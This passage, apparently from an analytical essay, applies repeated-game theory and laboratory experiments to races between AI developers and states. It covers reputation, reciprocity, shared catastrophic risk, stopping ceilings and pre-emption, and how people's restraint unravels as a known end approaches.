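This works even if nobody is fooled. Suppose Ann knows that Bob is selfish, but Bob isn't sure that she knows. He imitates the reciprocal type, hoping she is uncertain, and she pretends to be uncertain because she benefits from his restraint. Kreps and colleagues show that the same thing happens if Bob knows that Ann knows, but Ann isn't sure that he does. They conclude that restraint until near the end is rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that Bob is not reciprocal. Private hints about the end date protect restraint in a similar way, by leaving the rivals unsure about some of what the other knows.

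### Two rounds, with and without a prize

A two-round race can be worked out completely and shows how a decisive prize affects this kind of restraint. Suppose that with probability *m* the rival is reciprocal, meaning that it restrains in round 1 and copies the developer's round 1 move in round 2. Otherwise it is selfish and races in both rounds. A selfish rival has no reason to pretend to be reciprocal if it knows that the developer is selfish too, because the developer will race in round 2 regardless.

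The developer therefore only has to decide what to do in round 1. Without a prize, its expected totals are:

- restrain now: *m*(3 + 5) + (1 − *m*)(0 + 1) = 1 + 7*m*
- race now: *m*(5 + 1) + (1 − *m*)(1 + 1) = 2 + 4*m*

Restraint is worthwhile if *m* is at least 1/3. Against a reciprocal rival, the developer loses 2 now by holding back but gains 4 in the next round, when it can race while the rival is still restraining itself. Against a selfish rival, it loses 1 and gains nothing later.

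Now add a prize, V, and suppose that leads carry over. Holding back against a selfish rival now also costs the developer its half of the prize. Against a reciprocal rival, it wins the whole prize whether it races first in round 1 or in round 2, so it gains no extra share by waiting. The prize therefore counts only against restraint, and the threshold rises to

*m* ≥ (1 + V/2) / (3 + V/2).

If only the last round decides the prize, holding back in round 1 puts none of it at risk. A selfish rival will split the prize with the developer in either case. A reciprocal rival will split it too if the developer races now, since both will then race in round 2. But if the developer holds back now, the reciprocal rival will hold back in round 2, and the developer can take everything. The threshold falls to

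*m* ≥ 1 / (3 + V/2).

| Prize V | Chance of a reciprocal rival needed with a carried lead | Chance needed if only the last round counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 12 | 78% | 11% |
| 200 | 98% | 1% |

The same prize therefore discourages early restraint in one race and encourages it in the race that only the last round decides. In that second race, the developer holds back early to lull its rival and then beat it, so an observer who saw only the first round would think the race was going well.

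The thresholds change if the rival is equally unsure about the developer, because a selfish rival may then have a reason to hold back too. Without a prize, two selfish developers will both restrain in round 1 if *m* is at least 1/2. A prize of V = 12 still moves the threshold in opposite directions, raising it to 4/5 with a carried lead and lowering it to 1/5 if only the last round counts.

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) found a similar pattern in a model of two successive prisoner's dilemmas, where the total stakes are fixed but the split between rounds varies. Players differ in how much they like to cooperate, and many will cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to do the same. When more of the stakes come in round 2, more players cooperate in round 1 to encourage the other to cooperate later. But mutual cooperation in round 1 also becomes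 more likely to end in betrayal. Players earn the most when the stakes in round 2 are about one and a half to two times those in round 1, and an experiment confirmed that players earn more when the smaller stakes come first.

Andreoni and Samuelson apply this to wary countries, which might begin with cultural exchanges and work up to military treaties. In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 3 and V may be 200, so nearly all the stakes come at the end. Their result is therefore a reason not to rely on early goodwill in a race for a decisive prize.

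### Which type the players imagine

Restraint in these models depends on the kind of odd rival that the players have in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that a carefully chosen odd type can support almost any payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself, as in an endless game. The chance of meeting such a type can be arbitrarily small if the game is long enough.

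Suppose Ann and Bob each think there is a small chance that the other is committed to a lopsided pattern, in which Bob races every third round and Ann never does. If either departs from the pattern, a committed player races in every round from then on. A long enough race then has an equilibrium in which selfish players follow the pattern in almost every round. Bob averages about 3.7 per round and Ann averages 2, which she accepts because she would average about 1 if she departed from the pattern.

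Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one may argue for or against any of these equilibria by asking what kind of irrationality it needs. Reciprocity does well by this standard. Kreps and colleagues call tit-for-tat simple and natural, and note that it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A reciprocal rival deters racing less if it is forgiving. Suppose Ann is in a ten-round race with no prize, and her rival is either selfish, and would race in every round, or reciprocal. If the reciprocal type plays grim trigger, Ann should restrain in round 1 when she puts its chance at 1/19 or more, because racing would forfeit nine rounds of cooperation. If it plays tit-for-tat, the chance must be at least 1/2, because she can race in round 1, learn the rival's type from its first move, and make peace in the next round if it is reciprocal.

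If Ann expects Bob to show restraint whatever she does, she has no reason to hold back. This makes it harder to explain where a useful odd type would come from. *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) points out that simply changing what a player earns in each round can produce a commitment to always show restraint or always race, but neither commitment affects the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, requires a player to care about the pattern of play across rounds.

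They also show that tit-for-tat can be the only rational plan for a player with ordinary payoffs, but only if that player is unsure of its own payoffs and has intricate beliefs about its rival. If the players' only doubt is whether the payoffs differ slightly from those in the table, both race from the start, however long the race is. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) likewise calls the plausibility of committed types somewhat questionable, and instead studies players who are all tempted to break trust.

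Kreps and colleagues considered a simpler doubt, in which each developer allows a small chance that the other prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Restraint can then last until the final few rounds, but racing throughout may also be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. The doubt also has to be mutual. Suppose only Bob might prefer mutual restraint, while everyone knows that Ann prefers to race alone. Ann will race in the last round, so Bob will too, even if he prefers mutual restraint. Since both will race in the last round whatever happened earlier, restraint unravels from there back to the first round.

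Doubt can also weaken restraint. In Maor and Solan's model, players stop cooperating if they suspect each other of impatience, and a developer may fear that its rival will keep racing whatever the developer does. Conlon (2003) argues in *Hope springs eternal* that if no cooperative types exist, players will eventually learn this and cooperation will break down. Rivals may race for a decisive prize only once, which limits what they can learn from earlier races, but AI companies have been able to judge each other over many product launches.

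### Short races and the value of a reputation

The limit on racing doesn't depend on the length of the race, so it is much more reassuring about long races than short ones. With a 10 percent chance of a reciprocal rival, the proof doesn't guarantee any restraint in a race of 60 rounds, and a race between AI developers might last only a few rounds if each round is a new generation of models. Restraint may still occur, because the limit is loose.

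Restraint in a short race is even less likely when the prize is large and a lead carries over between rounds. With *n* rounds left, a developer that races alone now can secure *n* + 4 + V by racing to the end. Two selfish developers can earn at most 6*n* + V between them. If the chance of a reciprocal type is tiny, both can be sure to hold back only if 6*n* + V is at least twice *n* + 4 + V, so *n* must be at least V/4 + 2. For V = 200, this is 52 rounds, the same as the average length that restraint required when the end date was random. A small doubt about the rival can sustain restraint when the end date is known, but it can't guarantee restraint in a ten-round race for a prize of 200.

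In a longer race, doubt about the rival only postpones the breakdown of restraint. Selfish developers still race in the last round, and often in several before it. If AI systems are most dangerous just before the breakthrough, developers may be careful in 98 rounds out of 100 and still race in the two most dangerous ones.

A player also has reason to protect a reputation only while it can still bring future benefits. Weinstein and Yildiz mention that committed types might represent players who want to keep a good name for dealings outside the game. A decisive prize removes that motive, along with the fear of retaliation.

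A larger prize also increases what a reciprocal developer loses by holding back in the last round against a racer. The loss is 1 + V/2, or 101 when V = 200, so developers are likely to be reciprocal less often as the prize grows. This weakens the most encouraging number in the table above, the 1 percent chance of a reciprocal rival needed when only the last round counts. A prize of 200 lowers the chance needed, but it probably also lowers the actual chance.

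### Reciprocal types among companies and states

A company could try to become a reciprocal type by writing its commitments down. Anthropic, an AI developer, comes close to doing this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In an earlier version, it committed to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now says it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Instead, it has adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", which aim to keep it in line with those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

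In the running example, this change would be an improvement. Rivals gain nothing by matching a developer that holds back unconditionally, but they can gain by matching one that holds back only if they do. However, tit-for-tat starts by holding back, while Anthropic's commitments apply only once it is confident about the others. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could wait for the rest, and none would have to go first.

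The larger problem is that a company can rewrite its own rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company has no commitments left, only statements of intent. He thinks its track record of treating broken commitments as serious was very good for safety, and he regrets its loss. A rival that reasoned like Ann would now think Anthropic less likely to keep a promise under pressure, though it might also see the new conditions as easier to keep.

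Public promises are weak evidence of a company's intentions when a selfish company would make them too. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower AI development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive said his company would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. This offer doesn't show whether OpenAI is a reciprocal type, because a selfish company that wanted to look like one would also make it.

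David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for favorable regulation or an election-season ploy. His challenge fits the theory that restraint improves a player's reputation only if a selfish player might not have shown it. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, which its chief executive attributed to safety work. That is a bigger sacrifice than making a statement, but it doesn't by itself slow the development of any model. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading startups could in theory slow down at any time, though the startups' proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, regulation.

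Reciprocity also requires each side to see what the other has done. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development together. Without such tools, a developer may be willing to match a rival's restraint but unable to detect it.

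Domestic politics could create doubt about how a government will behave. Berkowitz describes American legislators who thought, shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, that cracking down on AI would win votes, while Huamani and Chan list President Trump's resistance as an obstacle to a slowdown. A foreign government could reasonably be unsure which side would win. But if voters only make the United States value mutual restraint more, the doubt is about American payoffs, and in the model of Kreps and colleagues, doubt about payoffs has to exist on both sides. Berkowitz reports no comparable debate in China. If everyone were certain that China preferred to race alone, a change in American opinion would not be enough to stop the unraveling.

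A rule that committed the United States to matching China's conduct would do more, because in the same model restraint requires only that one side be unsure whether the other will match its conduct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something more limited. He wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. The leader could then hold back without waiting for its rival, but only until its lead was gone, unless China slowed down too.

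## Shared disaster and reasoning backward toward a stop

Doubt about a rival can sustain restraint until the last few rounds, but selfish developers still race at the very end. Fear of a disaster that would ruin them both can change what they choose even in the last round.

Suppose that if either developer races in the last round, its haste may cause a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by *c* on average. If that round alone decides the prize, the payoffs are as follows:

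| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3 + V/2, 3 + V/2 | −*c*, 5 + V − *c* |
| **Developer races** | 5 + V − *c*, −*c* | 1 + V/2 − *c*, 1 + V/2 − *c* |

Racing against a restrained rival is now better than restraint only if *c* is less than 2 + V/2. Above that level, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, as in the one-round RAND model. The threshold is 2 with no prize and 102 with V = 200. In the second case, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough only if each developer would lose more than 1,020 in a disaster, about five times the prize. If a disaster only left the winner with nothing, its probability would have to be about one-half.

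The last round then no longer has to end in racing, so developers can reward earlier restraint with restraint in the last round, as they did with joint inspection. Suppose V = 200 and *c* = 103, and both developers plan to show restraint in every round, but to race in the last round if either has raced before. A developer that races in the second-to-last round gains 2, but then gets 101 − 103 = −2 in the last round instead of 103, a loss of 105.

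This threat has the same weakness as the threat to abandon joint inspection, but the weakness is worse here because the injured developer has to risk the disaster too. Both developers would rather forgive, but if the danger is concentrated in the last round, they give up only the safer rounds by doing so.

As in the RAND model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however terrible the disaster is, but restraint requires less trust when the disaster is larger. With V = 200, a developer should restrain if it puts the chance that its rival will restrain too at 101/(*c* − 1) or more. That threshold is 99 percent when *c* is 103, 50 percent when *c* is 203, and 10 percent when *c* is 1,011.

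### The race as a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. ASI is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

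The argument against racing starts from the same premises as the argument for it. Anyone who wants to race must think that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. But if ASI could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. Such an advantage would also probably require an abrupt jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. And whoever controlled ASI would dominate their own country as well as its enemies.

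The size of these dangers matters a great deal. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement with reliable verification cut the chance of China building ASI to 5 percent, the United States would hold back, although its own technology would be no more dangerous than before.

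The third danger, concentrated power, is the least certain to deter a government. It would harm a democracy's citizens, but the few people who would hold the power might welcome it. The argument is stronger for war and loss of control, which threaten the leaders too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a disaster must be to deter states from racing. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its technology as safe as possible. A state that pauses progresses more slowly but can still win. The model expresses the cost of disaster, *C*, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

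In the model, when evenly matched states compete in a winner-take-all contest whose result depends closely on capability, both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, pausing and racing are both equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on trust. Unlike in the running example, a bad enough disaster removes the racing equilibrium, because a state that pauses against a racer still wins 18 percent of the time, and those wins are safe.

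A smaller prize helps. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Unequal rivals can reach a fourth situation, which the paper calls subversion. If one state would win 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses however small the harm from disaster (*C*). Its rival keeps racing unless *C* exceeds about 3.9, since cutting safety is its only real chance of winning.

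Each state in this model chooses only once, so the model describes a possible last round, not a whole race. The paper suggests that in a longer contest, a state might pause only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its opponent.

### Two firms that stop by a ceiling

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use backward induction to show that competitors in a longer contest will stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each earns a continuous flow of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

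A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing all of them. The hazard rate measures this risk. At a hazard of 0.2, the chance of disaster over a short period is about 0.2 times the length of the period. The ceiling is the first point at which the hazard equals or exceeds the proportional gain a firm would get by advancing while an equally advanced rival stood still.

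The proof starts with a firm whose rival has already stopped. At the ceiling, the added danger of going on outweighs the profit this firm could gain, so it stops too. If both firms are still active at the ceiling, each knows that the other will see it stop and will stop at once, leaving the two level and safe. Going on is worth less than this even if the rival stands still, which is the best the firm could hope for. So neither firm goes past the ceiling.

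This reasoning works backward through the firms still active, and it holds even if the race has no last round. With more than two firms, each firm that stops can count on all the remaining firms to stop too.

One of the paper's examples is a contest for market share. Each firm's market grows with its own technology at a rate β, and γ measures how strongly a technological lead increases its share. For level firms, the proportional gain from advancing is β + γ/2. The hazard starts at a base level λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, so the ceiling is

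(1/κ) ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

With β = 0.3, γ = 1 and κ = 0.4, the gain is 0.8. The next table compares the ceiling with the point where the firms would stop if they could commit to stopping together, and with the floor, where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm stops between the floor and the ceiling.

| Base hazard | Best joint stop | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
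|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 63% |

A more dangerous technology makes the firms stop sooner, but the ceiling is still far from safe. At a base hazard of 0.2, firms that keep advancing toward the ceiling will probably destroy their industry before they reach it. If they could commit to the best joint stop, the chance of disaster would be 22 percent. They go further because each counts customers taken from its rival as a gain, even though neither takes any when both advance. These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for AI, but the gap between the ceiling and the best joint stop exists whenever a lead brings in extra customers.

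### Slow news and rivals who might never stop

The proof assumes that each firm sees the other stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. With the delay, a firm that stops falls behind for a while, and the danger continues until its rival finds out.

In the main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is 1 from the start and the discount rate is 0.1. The danger already exceeds the gain, so if each firm could see the other stop, both would stop immediately. A future in which both have stopped is worth 10 times current profit, compared with about 1.2 times for racing until disaster and about 0.7 times for stopping alone without the rival ever noticing.

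Safety is so valuable here that a firm will stop first even if its rival is unlikely to learn of the stop before disaster strikes. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if that news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. Disaster takes one unit on average, so the chance that the news arrives first would then be less than about 6 percent.

Faster news rules out endless racing, but it newly tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first, since the firm still racing gains a lead until it hears that its rival has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, which is short when news is fast because the lead to be gained is small. Under conditions that keep the danger and the damage from competition within limits, firms' average overshoot of the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the delay in news.

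Fear that the rival will never stop is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance, small or large, that each firm is a type that races forever, whatever happens. Doubt about the rival helped in the previous section's models because the unusual type answered restraint with restraint, but here the unusual type keeps racing. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational.

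| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | They can stop at once, and endless racing becomes unlikely |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. In the high zone, stopping first is worthwhile. At a trust level of 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent in any equilibrium. The thresholds between zones are low because a safe future is worth about eight times as much as racing. They would be higher if racing were less ruinous.

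In this model, getting news of a rival's stop faster can lead to disaster. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two can stop together. If it takes less, each would rather keep racing and check whether the other has really stopped, so the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Between those two delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be harmful when rivals trust each other very little.

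The ceiling also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could start again, threats to restart might keep a race going beyond the ceiling, though they might also support an earlier stop.

The argument also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If an advanced system remained dangerous for as long as it existed, stopping would only keep the danger from growing. A severe but constant hazard would then not deter a firm at all. The growing hazard in the market-share example would not deter it either, because the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4 while the gain from advancing is 0.8, and with these numbers the rule for stopping is never satisfied. Firms already living with great danger would also have less future profit to protect, so a higher hazard could prolong the race.

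### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh drop both assumptions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared two months later. Each firm can now choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, even if that firm has paused. Firms that pace themselves advance exactly as fast as safety does and face no danger.

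Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on the hazard of being ahead of safety. Suppose this hazard is constant, and a firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's. Two firms that are level gain an extra (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth if they race instead of pacing. If the hazard is lower than this gain, both prefer to race, and no agreement between them will help.

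A leading firm whose rival always races gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own profit growth if it slows to the safe speed, but it avoids the danger for as long as it leads. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and firms can sustain pacing with grim trigger. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing in every situation is not.

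Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, even though safer technology might seem to encourage speed. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, because safety advances almost as fast as firms could, so they lose little by waiting for it.

In the middle range, the firms' private interests already favor a slowdown, but only if each trusts the other to keep to it. The delay between building a model and deploying it, which hides a firm's progress from its rival, does the most harm in this range.

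Suppose rivals learn of new capabilities only after a fixed lag, and discount future profits at a rate of 3. At a hazard of 0.6, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 0.09, roughly a twentieth of the average time until a disaster. Pacing is worth only 4 percent more than racing at this hazard, so even a short head start is tempting. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61, a little over half the average time until a disaster. At hazards above 1, firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

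Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to METR, which assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection between states, because they expect energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements to reveal a project on the scale of ASI. Those signs might show that a project exists, but they would show much less about its progress, which is what matters for a lag.

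### The case that shared danger deters no one

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the prize. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer equally, so a state gains no protection by letting the other go first.

Suppose the prize is worth 200, deploying reduces the payoff by 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would do 1,000 in damage to each state. The state that deploys can expect 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −50. The other state can expect −200. Going first is better by 150, and this difference would be the same if the disaster were ten times as bad, because both payoffs include the same expected damage.

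With these numbers, going first beats going second whenever the prize is above 12.5, but it beats no deployment only if the prize is above 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region, because states there deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if no one deployed. If the disaster meant a loss of 10,000, the upper limit of the region would rise to about 2,500. On this account, greater danger makes the race more irrational from the outside without slowing it.

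A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks a rival's system would have only a 70 percent chance of being safe, it loses 300 instead of 200 by letting the rival go first. This motive grows with the size of the disaster, so leaders who are more worried about disaster may rush more.

Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. Sharing the prize is one change that would work. In the example, neither state would have a reason to go first if the loser received about 47 percent of it. A large financial penalty for deploying an uncertified system would also work, because only the deploying state would pay it, so it wouldn't cancel out.

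### Why the models disagree

Tan compares going first with going second, but it is also possible that neither state deploys. Each then gets 0, which is better than the −50 that a state expects from deploying alone. If both rush and are equally likely to be first, each expects −125. These payoffs form a stag hunt, the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and the size of the disaster doesn't cancel out. A state should wait if it is at least 60 percent confident that the other will. If the disaster would mean a loss of 10,000, 4 percent confidence is enough.

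Tan leaves this possibility out deliberately. The model describes a race already under way, in which each state takes the other's acceleration for granted. Someone who expects the rival to deploy regardless has no reason to make the comparison with 0. So the cancellation follows from an assumption about how the rival will respond to restraint, and the trust dilemma leaves that response open.

Distrust of a rival's competence limits how much a larger disaster can help. If each state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, the confidence needed in the example rises from 60 to 71 percent. The confidence needed falls as the disaster gets worse, but never below 20 percent.

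A better argument than the cancellation also supports Tan's conclusion. Suppose both states can see that the prize will grow by 10 each round. When it reaches 270, deploying alone is worth 6, so waiting is no longer an equilibrium and both rush, which gives each an average of −97. One round earlier, at a prize of 260, deploying alone is worth −2, which is much better than −97, so both rush then instead. The same comparison moves the rush back to 250, then to 240, and so on until the prize is close to the level at which going first has no advantage.

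The threat of a shared disaster therefore fails to hold the race back if both sides can foresee a date when deploying alone will be worthwhile. This is pre-emption, and the date works much like a known last round. Safety research could bring the date closer, because with the prize fixed at 200, deploying alone becomes worthwhile once the chance that the system is safe rises from 80 to about 84 percent.

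Nothing like this happens in either of Fudenberg and Koh's models. In *Racing to Ruin*, continuing becomes less attractive as the technology advances, so firms that have reached the ceiling have no later opportunity to fear. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety improves, but firms can advance together as it does, and neither gains anything permanent from a slight lead.

That depends on how the firms are paid. They earn profits for as long as the industry survives, and a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business. Neither model has a decisive prize at the end. Suppose the market-share example, with a base hazard of 0.2, had a prize for the first firm to get one unit past the ceiling. A firm whose rival had stopped at the ceiling would face a 63 percent chance of disaster on the way to the prize. It would still go on if the prize were worth roughly three times the profits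 it could keep by stopping. Its rival, foreseeing this, could no longer count on it to stop too, and the first step of the proof would fail.

Three times future profits is a low limit for a prize that is supposed to settle a rivalry for good, so the ceiling is a better guide to companies that expect to keep sharing a market than to states that fear conquest. For those states to stop, the danger of the final step alone would have to outweigh the prize, because by then a developer has already survived all the earlier risks.

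## How people and language models behave as the end approaches

In 1950, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. It had only two players, who often cooperated even though the number of rounds was fixed. Later experiments have also found that people who know exactly when a game will end rarely race in every round. They usually hold back until near the end, but they start racing gradually earlier as they gain experience.

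Most subjects in these experiments played a plain prisoner's dilemma, not a technology race. They usually played several rounds with the same partner in each game and changed partners between games.

### Learning to restrain, then learning to stop

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. In each round, both players earned 60 pfennigs if both showed restraint and 10 if both raced. A player who raced alone earned 145, while the other lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices over an intercom and wrote down their reasons.

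The pairs learned over repeated games to restrain first and race later. In each of the first seven games, at most six of the 18 pairs restrained together for at least the first four rounds and then raced to the end once either member had raced. By the thirteenth game, 16 pairs did so, and in the last five games 96 percent did.

Once the students had learned this pattern, they began to race earlier. The average round in which they planned to race first fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. When a partner raced first, Selten and Stoecker inferred the other student's plan from the written reasons and stated expectations. At that pace, the planned round would reach the start of the game after about 43 more games, but Selten and Stoecker thought it might settle before reaching the start.

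The students believed they would never meet the same partner twice, but they were playing in six separate groups of six. By the last game, the average planned round was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another, so people with the same payoffs and the same known ending can develop quite different habits.

Selten and Stoecker explain the shift with a simple learning rule. A student whose partner raced first may plan to race one round earlier in the next game, while a student who raced first may plan to wait one round longer, because the partner might have kept holding back. Only 21 of 585 observed reactions went in a direction the rule excludes. Restraint can therefore unravel among people who never reason back from the last round, as long as they learn to race earlier after a partner races first.

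Selten and Stoecker object to the theory that players show restraint because their rival might be a reciprocal type. Under this theory, they argue, even beginners should show restraint until near the end, but their students had to learn to do so. They also doubt that the students simply valued cooperation, because most of them abandoned it when the end was near. Three students did follow grim trigger through the last round.

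Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the reciprocal-type theory more directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Subjects who were told they had a 50 percent chance of playing against a computer that used tit-for-tat showed more restraint. But as subjects gained experience, the first instance of racing came later on average, the opposite of what Selten and Stoecker had found.

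### Why the experiments seemed to disagree

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) resolved much of this conflict. They reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier studies with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's, and ran a new experiment in which most subjects played 30 games.

Their explanation depends on what they call a threshold strategy. A player using one restrains until a chosen round, or until the partner races if that comes sooner, and then races to the end. Beginners often switch back and forth instead, for example racing in round 2, restraining in round 4 and racing again in round 6. In the treatments with eight or more rounds, less than half of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first game. By the last game, more than three-quarters did in all but one of these treatments.

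Experience therefore delays the average first race by ending random racing in the early rounds, but also brings it forward by leading players to choose earlier thresholds. Studies that report only the average combine these effects, so whether the average moves later or earlier depends on which change is faster.

The clearest example comes from the new experiment's eight-round game with a modest temptation to race. Over 30 games, first-round restraint rose to almost 90 percent. But among pairs that didn't race in the first round, the most common round for the first race moved one round earlier every ten games. So players were becoming more cooperative at the start of the game while restraint was already unraveling from the end.

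### The size of the temptation

Payoffs strongly affected restraint, although backward induction predicts racing in every round of all these games. Embrey and colleagues summarize the payoffs by how confident a player must be in the partner before restraint is worthwhile. They consider only two strategies, grim trigger and racing in every round, and calculate how likely the partner must be to use grim trigger for both strategies to earn the same.

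Suppose that mutual racing is worth 0 and mutual restraint is worth 1. If a lone racer gets 1 + *g*, a player who restrains alone loses *ℓ*, and the game lasts *H* rounds, the required confidence is

*ℓ* / (*H* − 1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

In the running example, *g* is 1 and *ℓ* is ½, so a ten-round race without a prize requires a confidence of only 1/17, or about 6 percent.

The new experiment combined two sets of payoffs with two game lengths. In the easier game, *g* was 1 and *ℓ* was 1.42, and in the harder game, *g* was 2.5 and *ℓ* was 2.83.

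| Game | Confidence required | First-round restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, 8 rounds | 19% | Rises to almost 90% |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 39% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 41% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Harder, 4 rounds | 85% | Falls quickly to about 20% |

The harder eight-round game requires almost the same confidence as the easier four-round game, but backward induction takes twice as many steps. First-round restraint did not differ significantly between the two. This counts against the common explanation that people show restraint in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. A longer game seems to encourage restraint mainly because players have more time to benefit from it, and a larger temptation can cancel that effect.

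### How far back the unraveling goes

A laboratory session is too short to show whether restraint eventually disappears, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject's choices and simulated much longer sessions. Restraint soon fell below 10 percent in three of the four games, but it lasted far longer in the easier eight-round game. After 1,000 simulated games, it was still declining slowly there. Players still often showed restraint in the first round, but only 20 percent of the time in round 4 and 1 percent in round 8.

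Payoffs explain most of this difference. Simulated players from the easier eight-round game were given the harder payoffs but kept the same starting beliefs and learning habits, and their restraint fell below 10 percent after fewer than 50 games. Removing the most cooperative players sped up the unraveling only a little.

Restraint may last longer in the easier game because mistakes there reduce players' payoffs so little. By the last game of the experiment, the most profitable strategy was to start racing in round 5 or 6, but players who waited longer lost little on average. This resembles Radner's theory about players who settle for nearly the best result, except that his players accept a small loss indefinitely, while the subjects were slowly learning to avoid it.

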